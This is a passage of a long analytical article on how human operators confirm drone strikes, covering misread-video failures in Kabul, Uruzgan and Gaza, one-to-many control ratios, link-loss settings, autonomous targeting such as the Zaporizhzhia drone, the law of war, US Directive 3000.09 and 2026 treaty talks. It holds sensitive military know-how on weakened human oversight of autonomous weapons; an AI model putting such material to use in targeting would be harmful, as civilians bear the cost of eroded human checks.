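A second aircraft can also provide another view. In Gaza, the drone that followed the guards' car recorded the best evidence that the gunmen had gone elsewhere, but the brigade did not draw the obvious conclusion from comparing the two videos. An operator with five aircraft has more views to compare and less time to do it, so software that tracks how many armed people have gone where might be more useful than another camera.

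Video recordings could improve decisions as well as investigations. In Kabul, people found signs of children in the footage soon after the strike. Replaying the last two minutes before the launch might have revealed the same signs in time, although the car could have driven off during the replay. If the target is a building that will still be there in an hour, a replay uses little more than battery power.

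Records are less complete than they seem. The missing reports in Uruzgan concerned the most disputed part of the morning, and Binskin could not hear what the operators in Gaza were telling each other because the video had no sound. To learn from its mistakes, a unit needs to keep the chat messages, the radio traffic and a record of when the pilot was looking at each feed.

### Why these cases give no error rate

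These cases became public because the strikes failed, and the inquiries do not give the number of comparable strikes, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often video confirmation fails. Three such mistakes in 30 comparable strikes would be an error rate of 10%, while three in 3,000 would be 0.1%.

The count of mistakes is also incomplete. Several governments wanted an explanation for the deaths in Gaza, and the driver in Kabul worked for an American aid group. People without such connections may die in the same way without a public inquiry. In The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), the American military said it investigates "each credible instance" of civilian harm. This policy leaves out true reports that the military does not find credible.

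Said repeatedly warned against generalising from Kabul, which he described as a "very unique" strike made quickly under a severe threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that the case still raises profound questions about American drone strike methods. Said is right that one case can't show how often such errors happen. But the same bias and communication failures appear in Uruzgan and Gaza, in different years and two different armies, so the causes were not unique to Kabul.

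Misread video is only one cause of wrong strikes. On 28 February 2026 an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 175 people, most of them children, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The strike resulted from target coordinates based on outdated intelligence about a neighbouring military base, according to preliminary findings reported by KEYT. Published accounts do not describe anyone confirming the target by live video.

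The successes are even harder to count. If the Israeli brigade had accepted the refusal at the warehouse, nobody outside the army would have known that it had nearly attacked an aid convoy. Having many people watch for a long time may prevent far more wrong strikes than it fails to prevent, but these three cases could not show that. To find out, a unit would have to record every attack that someone refused or broke off, with the reason, and later check who the people on the video were.

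## What exactly does the operator approve, and what happens if the link fails?

An operator who "approves the strike" may be approving one drop onto a roof they are looking at, a later attack by software on a marked vehicle, or an attack on any vehicle of a certain type that a drone finds in an area. In some systems the operator approves nothing and can only stop an attack. If the link fails, the drone may fly home, wait, give up the attack or carry on, depending on what somebody decided before take-off. Carrying on saves missions, but nobody can then call off a mistaken strike.

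These arrangements differ in what the operator knows when deciding and in how long that decision must remain valid before the weapon strikes.

### Approving each drop

A pilot at Lasar's Group who approves a drop sees the target through the camera of the aircraft that will bomb it and knows exactly when the munition will fall. The pilot can choose not to release the munition if someone walks into view, and the approval has to remain valid only for the few seconds of the fall.

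The pilot can still be wrong about the target, because the judgement that a house is a command post usually comes from reconnaissance. If the link fails before the drop, nobody can approve it, so no bomb falls and the unit loses the sortie.

### Approving a marked target

Many one-way attack drones in Ukraine now use target lock, in which the operator finds a target and marks it on the video, and software steers the drone through the last part of the attack. Both sides use this routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. In Ukrainian defence ministry tests in September, each drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 500 metres in 25 seconds, long enough for a person to walk 35 metres. The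 operator's decision therefore rests on a recent picture, provided the software stays locked on to the right vehicle.

Approval has to stay valid for longer when one aircraft finds the target and others attack it. Swarmer's operator orders strikes on targets marked in the scout's video. According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, the software then times each bomber's attack based on its distance from the target, remaining battery and available munitions. None of these depends on who is near the target. The operator can abort the mission only during a transmission, which happens once a minute. If transmissions come at regular intervals, an operator who notices a child 20 seconds before a drop has a one-in-three chance of stopping it.

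No attack by Swarmer's system starts without an operator's order, so the operator has more than the veto implied by Defense One's description of the role as hands-off and supervisory. But the software decides how many times to attack, and an operator who thought one small bomb acceptable next to an occupied house may not have judged the effect of 20.

Nemyx, Auterion's swarm software, also separates choosing a target from attacking it. In a demonstration with eight FPV drones and two fixed-wing aircraft, people set the target, and the software handled timing and divided the targets among the aircraft, according to Resilience Media. In a simulated engagement at a military exercise, an operator marked four light vehicles on the video, and the drones flew to them and attacked without further input, according to Auterion. Rozouvan's *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of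 UAVs in swarm* reports that the company has shown at least 20 drones working together.

Auterion (2026) announced that one person had commanded three drones that struck three separate targets simultaneously in a live-fire test in Florida for the Pentagon's Swarm Forge project. Nobody can take a careful last look at three targets at the same moment, so the operator must have given up that look for at least two of them and made the real decision about them earlier.

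One approval may also have to cover several waves of attack. In Forces News' *AI-powered swarms that pick their own targets*, the drone writer David Hambling describes a commander who looks at what the scouts have found and orders the swarm to "attack that, that and that". After the first wave, a scout checks the damage, and follow-up drones go to whatever is still standing. By then a truck full of soldiers may be a damaged truck full of wounded men, whom the law protects. Software that checks only whether the truck is destroyed will miss that change.

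### Approving an area or a type of target

In a Swedish test in January 2026, people set the mission parameters and pressed a button to start the mission, but the drone chose the individual target. The drone came from the Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme of the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors, and the startup Scaleout Systems supplied the AI. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle above the other objects it had found, flew to it and dropped an explosive. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the whole mission took under 320 seconds.

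The person who pressed the button knew the area and the instructions, but not which object the drone would attack, and that approval had to cover the whole flight. A reserve pilot could have stepped in, but had less than two minutes to do so once the search was over. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the drone had a working connection throughout, although it did not need one. The test shows that small onboard software can find and rank military vehicles on a snowy range, but it is much weaker evidence that the software could do so on a road where some of the vehicles belong to farmers.

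Russian operators gave similarly broad approval to an attack on 6 July 2026, with no pilot able to take over. They launched about six drones towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 km from the front. Investigators who took the wreckage apart found cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Hindustan Times, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the software on one drone most likely picked out propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed and hit the wall of an apartment building, killing three of the people sheltering there. Kateryna Bondar of the Washington think tank CSIS called it the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting.

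A human pilot might also have missed, but a pilot with a link could have seen the people by the building and turned the drone away. The Russian operators could do nothing after launch. They had chosen the neighbourhood and knew what kind of object the software would look for, but they didn't know who would be there when the drone arrived.

The Russian V2U drone also seems to work this way. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian analysts found no components for operator control in the V2Us they examined. It adds that Russia has kept developing the drone despite civilian casualties.

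A narrow approval can also turn into a broad one during the flight. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm to attack a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them one by one.

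At 20 km/h, a tank can travel 6.7 km in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. After two minutes, the circle would cover only 1.4 square kilometres. A swarm searching the larger circle may well find tanks that were never part of the formation, or other vehicles that resemble tanks. The drones would then in effect be attacking a type of target in an area, rather than the group of tanks the commander approved.

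### Holding only a veto

In the human-on-the-loop arrangement, the operator has only a veto. In one respect this gives more control than approving an area does. An operator with a working link can see the target the software has chosen, which the people who launched the Zaporizhzhia drones could not do.

The veto does little if the operator is watching another feed. Suppose the software allows 30 seconds for an objection, as one version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulation did, and the operator watches five feeds in turn for 30 seconds each. The chance that the operator sees the right feed at some point in those 30 seconds is (30 + 30) / 150, or 40%. An alert can draw the operator's attention, but if two aircraft raise alerts at the same time, the operator has to divide the 30 seconds between them.

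The same drone can wait for the operator's approval before attacking, or attack unless the operator vetoes it. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out an entire mission by themselves, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop". But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target. An army could therefore switch from approval to veto by changing a rule or a setting, and nobody watching the drone would see a difference. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could tell what the software did because the computer in the wreckage was unencrypted.

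The reserve pilot in the ALMA test had only one drone to watch, so the test is a poor guide to how a veto would work in combat. If every drone needs a reserve pilot, as in the British demonstration reported by Janes, the ratio of operators to aircraft returns to one to one.

| The operator's decision | What the operator knows | How long the decision has to hold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves one drop | The live picture from the aircraft that will drop the munition | Seconds | Lasar's Group |
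| Marks a target for the drone's final approach | The live picture until the software takes over | About 25 seconds from 500 m | Target lock |
| Marks targets for other drones to attack | The scout's picture, but not which drone will attack or when | Until the last attack, possibly after several waves | Swarmer, Nemyx |
| Approves an area or a type of target | The place and the software's instructions | The whole flight | ALMA test, Zaporizhzhia |
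| Can only veto | The target on the screen, if the operator is watching | Until the weapon strikes, if the link lasts | Altius as marketed |

### When the link fails

Ukrainian operators often lose contact with a drone before it reaches its target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for Ukraine's 413th regiment, blamed both Russian interference and the design of the drones, according to UNIAN's summary of a Business Insider report. One mid-range strike drone connects through Starlink and can lose the satellite when it dives steeply. An army has to decide in advance what the drone should do next, and it has four main options:

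- **Return.** The drone flies home with its munitions. Nobody dies in a mistaken strike, but the flight is wasted, and a one-way drone may not have the range to come back.
- **Wait.** The drone circles until contact resumes. This suits short interruptions, but it uses up battery, gives the enemy more time to shoot, and lets the operator's information go out of date.
- **Abort.** The drone gives up the attack without trying to get home. The army loses the aircraft, and explosives may come down somewhere nobody has checked.
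- **Continue.** The drone attacks the target that the operator approved. The mission goes ahead, but nobody can stop it if the operator made a mistake or a civilian arrives.

Suppose 30 drones lose contact after an operator has approved their targets. If the links had held, the operator would have called off three of the attacks in the final minutes, because something had changed or a closer look revealed a mistake. Suppose also that half the links come back while the drones can still wait, and that the three bad attacks are spread evenly between the drones that reconnect and those that don't.

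| Instruction after losing contact | Intended strikes carried out | Intended strikes lost | Attacks the operator would have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return or abort | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Wait, then return | 13.5 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Wait, then continue | 27 | 0 | 1.5 or more |
| Continue at once | 27 | 0 | 3 |

The figure of 1.5 may be too low because the delay gives the situation more time to change. If drones return as soon as the link fails, the unit gives up nine intended strikes for every bad one it prevents. If the operator would have called off half the attacks, as might happen in a village, the unit would give up only one. A unit could estimate its own figure by recording how often operators call off approved attacks when the link holds. Without that record, a commander who chooses "continue" can only guess how many people the rule will kill by mistake.

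Commanders have strong reasons to choose "continue". The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says its target-lock module raises hit rates two to five times, although some of that gain presumably comes from better steering when the link is working. Ukraine says that during Operation Spiderweb, its attack on Russian airbases in June 2025, some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. Their warheads were set to arm automatically when they detected targets. Bombers parked on a military airfield seldom move and have few civilians around them, so an operator would rarely have wanted to stop such an attack, but the same instruction would be far more dangerous over a city.

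"Continue" can also mean more than one thing. CHIP reports that a Nemyx drone that loses all contact with its operator keeps trying to complete its assigned task, which might be limited to a marked vehicle or might be broader. Benjamin Obese-Jecty, a British member of parliament and former infantry officer, said in a Westminster debate that a drone out of contact could in theory switch to a target it ranked higher. He worried about whether the target would still be valid "right up to the last safe moment". An army could partly address this by forbidding the software to replace a missing target, so that the drone would have to give up if it could not find the vehicle the operator marked.

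An approval could also expire. At the earlier example's rate of one arrival every ten minutes, the chance that someone has arrived since the operator looked is 4% after 25 seconds and 86% after 20 minutes. If the link fails, a drone on its final approach might therefore continue, while one that has just left for a distant target turns back. Armies can also let a machine keep moving without letting it attack. Euromaidan Press describes Ukrainian ground robots that cross short stretches without a link on their own before the operator takes over again.

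With a veto, losing contact is more serious because it removes the only human check. The army can program the drone to hold fire when it can't receive an objection, but then enemy interference stops the attack. If the drone attacks anyway, the enemy can remove the veto by interfering with the link. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that a 2026 US presidential memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which includes the ability to take corrective action. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a drone that fires when its operator can no longer correct it.

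### Why higher ratios bring earlier and broader approval

Fan-out also shows when individual approvals become impossible. In the earlier example, with 50 minutes of unattended flight per cycle, it was 17.7 aircraft for three-minute strikes and 6 for ten-minute ones. Five bombers are below both figures, so a pilot at Lasar's Group can in principle approve every drop, if the aircraft don't all arrive at once. Above the fan-out, the operator has to spend less time on each target or let one decision cover several:

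average number of strikes per approval = number of aircraft / fan-out

With 25 aircraft, each approval would have to cover 1.4 strikes if a check takes three minutes and 4.2 if it takes ten. With 100 aircraft, the figures are 5.7 and 16.7. In January, Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones. If drones like these flew the same cycle and each attacked a separate target, each approval would have to cover at least 11 strikes.

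An operator with more drones also has to approve targets earlier when the strikes must land together. If the operator takes one minute to mark each of 20 targets and the drones wait for the full list before attacking, the first approval is 19 minutes old by then, about the age of the tank sighting in Just Security's example. With five targets it would be four minutes old. Lost links also become more common, because more aircraft wait longer between approval and attack. An army that relies on early approvals therefore has more reason to program its drones to continue without contact.

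The Cipher Brief warns that when there are more targets than any operator could review, an army can keep a human in the loop in name only. The operator still clicks "approve", but without judging each target. This is difficult to change during a mission. Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) points out that engineers and commanders fix where the human decision sits long before a swarm flies, when they decide how it combines its drones' readings into one action. In its example of a swarm that follows a lead drone, every follower inherits the leader's mistake.

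A broad approval can still be better than several hurried ones. A commander with 20 minutes and 20 targets can study each target for one minute, or all of them together for 20. If the targets are bombers on one airfield, studying them together is probably better, because the facts that make one aircraft a lawful target apply to the rest. If they are 20 vehicles on a public road, the commander learns little about one truck by studying another. The Israeli brigade that attacked the World Central Kitchen convoy made the mistake of judging three cars together.

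## What do law and military policy require before a weapon is released?

The law of war requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, to refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. These duties are the same whether a pilot controls one bomber or 50. Neither the treaties nor the main American policy on autonomous weapons requires a person to approve each release, and neither limits how many aircraft one operator may control. Any legal limit on that number has to come from the duty to verify targets, and how strict that duty is depends on what "feasible" means.

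### Duties before an attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, contains the fullest version of these rules. Its principle of distinction requires the sides in a war to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A truck full of shells qualifies, unlike one carrying bread for a village.

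When in doubt, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house, school or place of worship is in civilian use. The mansion that the Nemesis crew bombed was protected by this presumption until daytime footage gave the regiment evidence against civilian use. The protocol doesn't define doubt as a percentage. But in the earlier village-search example, fewer than half of the software's flags that a careful reviewer approved were right, and a commander who knew that could hardly claim to have verified the targets.

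The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The comparison depends on what the commander could expect beforehand, so the harm a strike actually causes does not by itself determine whether it was lawful. If a single order can lead to repeated attacks, as with Swarmer's software, the operator has to weigh the expected harm from all of them.

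Article 57 of the protocol sets out how to apply these principles. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected, as hospitals are. They must also choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The Israeli brigade that hit the World Central Kitchen convoy with three strikes could have stopped after the first or the second.

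These rules cover every kind of weapon. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that they already apply to autonomous weapons, although states have not agreed on any special rules for them.

### Who has to follow these rules

The protocol binds more than 170 states, including Ukraine, Russia, the United Kingdom and Sweden. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Both must still follow customary international law, the rules that arise from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. In a 2005 study, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) classified the duties to verify targets and to cancel mistaken attacks as customary law in both civil wars and wars between states.

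The United States does not accept everything in that study, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to tell commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The American crews in Uruzgan and Kabul and the Israeli brigade in Gaza therefore had broadly the same duties as a Ukrainian bomber pilot. The main difference is that a state outside the treaty can dispute the exact wording, including how much "everything" adds to "feasible".

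### What is feasible when a check lasts seconds?

The United Kingdom and several other states declared when they ratified the protocol that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible, considering all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. That definition leaves room for disagreement about one-to-many control. For example, if a commander sends 20 bombers to attack 20 vehicles on a road within ten minutes, and one pilot must approve the strikes, the pilot has an average of 30 seconds for each.

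The commander can argue that the pilot did everything feasible in those 30 seconds, since trained pilots are scarce, the vehicles were moving, and the law lets commanders take military needs into account. No treaty obliges an army to hire more reviewers or buy better cameras.

A committee's review of NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, done for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal, gives this argument some support. NATO aircraft bombed a column of refugees near Gjakova, in Kosovo, and killed 70 to 75 people. Many of NATO's flights stayed above 15,000 feet (4,600 m) to avoid air defences, which made it harder to see what was on the ground. The committee found nothing unlawful in flying that high. It noted that most of the aircraft in the Gjakova attack carried one person, who had to fly and identify the target at the same time. It did not recommend a criminal investigation.

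The opposing argument is that the commander created the shortage of time. Article 57 applies to people who plan attacks and those who carry them out, so it covers the choice of the ratio of aircraft to pilots. Before take-off, the commander could have sent fewer aircraft, staggered them or asked a second pilot to help. If any of these was possible, a longer check was feasible. The NATO committee also supports this argument. It held that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating target information, and must direct their forces to use the technical means available to identify targets. It also thought that the crews at Gjakova could have benefited from looking earlier from a lower altitude.

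The second argument seems stronger when the commander had a realistic alternative. If three other pilots were free nearby, the commander could have avoided the 30-second limit by splitting the work between four people, which would have given each target two minutes. The case for a short check is much better if no other pilot was available and the vehicles were carrying troops to an assault already under way.

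Even then, a shortage of pilots can justify only a shorter check, not an attack on a target that is still in doubt when the check ends. Thirty seconds may be enough to confirm a column of tanks in an open field. But if the picture could equally show soldiers or a family, the presumption of civilian status should stop the strike. Some states read the presumption more narrowly. The United Kingdom declared that it applies only where substantial doubt remains, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect their troops.

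The duty to cancel raises a similar problem, because it begins only when a mistake "becomes apparent". A pilot watching another feed will not see a child walk into the yard, so under a narrow reading of the rule, a commander could make the duty arise less often by assigning more aircraft to each pilot. But Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, which supports an argument that somebody has to be watching.

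The law does not ban weapons that can't be called back, such as artillery shells. But a commander who uses one has to rely on the check made before launch, and that check has to stay valid for the whole flight. This takes more care for a drone that flies 20 minutes without a link than for a shell that lands within a minute or two.

### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on weapons with autonomous functions. Its central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The 2012 version it replaced used the same phrase.

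The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human input. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person can interrupt, which corresponds to a human on the loop.

| Class | Who selects the target | Nearest example in drone bombing | Review by senior officials? |
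|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, individually or as a specific group | Swarm that attacks vehicles an operator marked on video | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Software, while a person can stop it | Bomber that strikes unless the operator objects | Yes, except for certain defensive uses |
| Other autonomous weapons | Software | Drone that searches an area for armoured vehicles and attacks one | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

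The senior review applies to the weapon rather than to individual strikes. Three officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before forces receive it. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

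The exception for operator-supervised weapons covers only those that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against equipment, such as an incoming missile. A bomber that picked its own targets on the ground would need the review even if a person could veto its choices.

The directive does not require a person to approve each release. In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may find possible targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as an operator decides which targets or groups to attack. One decision can cover many bombs, because the Department of Defense counts "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a specific group. A model of tank does not count, so a weapon ordered to attack any T-72 in an area would be autonomous. The approvals used with Swarmer and Nemyx, where an operator marks targets for other aircraft, probably meet the definition of semi-autonomous.

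The directive also sets no operator-to-aircraft ratio and no minimum time for looking at a target. A swarm of 100 drones could therefore avoid the senior review if one hurried operator marked every target, while a single drone that chose its own target would need it.

A few general requirements could indirectly limit how many drones one operator supervises. The services must test weapons under realistic conditions, make the controls easy for a trained operator to understand, and certify that operators can exercise appropriate judgment. The Pentagon's definition of "failure" includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, so it would cover a system that led overloaded operators to approve wrong targets. But testers would find this failure only if they tried the system with as many drones per operator as units use in combat and planted some wrong targets.

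A weapon must also complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or else break off or obtain new instructions. This requirement helps prevent attacks based on outdated approvals. For example, a brigade that wanted its swarm to attack a tank formation within five minutes could use the rule to stop the drones from hunting for scattered tanks after 20 minutes. How strict the rule is depends on the limits people set before launch.

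### The dispute over definitions

The Arms Control Association objects that the Pentagon has never clarified the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". American diplomats defended the phrase in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, arguing that no fixed level suits every weapon and situation. That is reasonable, since a ship's gun has only seconds to stop a missile, while a bomber over a house usually has more time. But without examples or tests, two officers can both cite the directive and still disagree about whether 20 seconds per target is appropriate.

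Gubrud (2015) argued that the original directive in effect approved semi-autonomous weapons, including ones meant to kill people, by exempting them from review. The 2023 text keeps that exemption. Others commonly misread the directive as a ban, but Lawfare points out that it bans no type of weapon and only determines which ones need additional scrutiny.

The classes can also overlap. Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* gives the example of a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells and fits more than one definition depending on its mode. The 2023 text partly addresses this by requiring the review for any weapon with an autonomous mode, unless an exception applies. That should cover a drone that can switch from waiting for approval to attacking unless someone objects, but it would not help if the developer added the second mode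 later without telling anyone.

The directive applies only to the Defense Department and not to the CIA, which has carried out many drone strikes, as Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* notes.

*Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in early June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered the Pentagon to update its policy. Just Security reports that the memorandum allowed 90 days for a new version of Directive 3000.09, which put the deadline in early September. In that article, published in July, Noah Tan argued that the definitions need an update but not an overhaul. In October, a Georgetown University analyst still referred to "appropriate levels of human judgment" as the department's term, so the phrase still seems to be in use, though the rules around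 it may change.

American doctrine, the guidance on how forces should fight, has already changed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting publication that the Pentagon revised in April without releasing it. The publication says current systems have a human in the loop and describes future ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, since the official was describing current systems and the quoted passage is about future ones.

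### British and Ukrainian policy

The British government says that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement", and that it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports these positions and contracts for 26 companies to speed up targeting decisions with AI. The British phrase is no more precise than the American one, and it also leaves open how many aircraft one person may handle.

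British policy may be loosening. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that defence officials were considering in June whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One argued that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". However, UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that after the November talks in Geneva, the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that people must remain responsible and accountable for decisions to use force.

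Britain's choices will also depend on its partners. In August, Britain became the first foreign country with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data, and in September it announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) argues that the government should add mandatory testing and be more open about how it uses military AI.

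In practice, Ukraine still leaves the decision to strike to an operator, which shows its position more clearly than any single policy document. LB.ua reported that in Geneva, Ukraine was among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

### The 2026 treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

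On 5 September 2026 these states agreed on a non-binding text that could serve as a basis for international rules. The United States and Russia, which prefer national guidelines to a treaty, both pushed for late changes, including to the section on human judgement and control, according to TechRadar. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report, adds that Washington wanted flexibility on how people exercise that judgement. Nicole van Rooijen, head of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, said three years of work had been "substantially diluted in the last hours".

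The text went to the convention's five-yearly review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) reports that campaigners wanted one year to negotiate a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations.

The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with only an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no promise that it will be binding, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Activists mainly blamed Russia for the obstruction and said the United States also wanted fewer restrictions. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that a group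 of government experts will now draft the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. Both have a point. States that had previously agreed only to keep talking now have a document to write, but those that resisted binding rules in November can do so again in 2028. Supporters could instead pursue a treaty through the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto and 163 states backed negotiations in a committee in October. Such a treaty would probably not include the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons.

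Even a strong treaty might not cover many bomber drones. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that directly target people. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was most likely looking for propane tanks, so only the ban on unpredictable weapons might have covered it. A treaty on weapons that select their own targets would not apply to an operator who approves 100 targets at a few seconds each. That case would still fall under the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets.

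### A new command and a small oversight office

The Pentagon is reorganising to field many more uncrewed weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November sets 7 January 2027 as the deadline for proposing its first commander and 1 October 2027 as the date it begins operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

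The command does not exist yet. The president could create it under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation, as the National Law Review explains. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command.

The mission statement Vincent quotes is about building affordable uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. It does not mention human judgement, but one-sentence mission statements rarely cover such things, and Directive 3000.09 would apply to the command anyway. The planned robotics career fields may affect target confirmation more, because they will help determine how many trained people are available to check targets.

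Directive 3000.09 requires the AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, but the office that is supposed to guide responsible use of AI is understaffed for these plans. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 14 October that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the strategy's 64 tasks were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter.

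The GAO also surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of them for identifying targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and the sample was small, so the figures can't be extended to the rest. The uncertainty about monitoring is still worrying, because software that recognises vehicles well in one place can fail in another, and someone has to notice when it does. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and write a charter for the council, but had done neither by 22 October.

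## Who is answerable for a wrong strike that an operator approved?

The operator, the commander who set the working conditions, the officials who accepted the software and the company that wrote it can all share the blame for a wrong strike. Criminal courts seldom convict any of them, because war crimes require a guilty state of mind and most wrong strikes are mistakes. The state is responsible for what its forces do even if no individual is guilty, but victims have few ways to make it pay compensation.

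Suppose a superior has ordered that one operator supervise five bombers. Software labels a truck as military, the operator looks at it for eight seconds and approves the drop, and the truck turns out to be carrying a family.

### Was the operator's mistake a crime?

The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The prosecutor has to prove intent and knowledge, and a mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the accused had neither. An operator who believed a civilian truck was military did not intend to attack civilians, however careless that belief was.

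Some courts accept a lower standard. Additional Protocol I covers "wilful" attacks on civilians. In 2003 the Yugoslavia war-crimes tribunal, trying a Bosnian Serb general over the siege of Sarajevo, held that "wilful" includes recklessness but not negligence. A reckless operator realises that the truck may well be civilian and attacks anyway, while a negligent one fails to realise it. Eight seconds of viewing would prove haste, but to prove recklessness a prosecutor would need more, such as evidence that the operator saw a child beside the truck or knew that most of the software's flags in that area were wrong.

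The international law blog Opinio Juris covered the Uruzgan strike in a 2010 post titled *Negligent Attack in Afghanistan Kills 20+*. If the strike was negligent, it falls below both standards.

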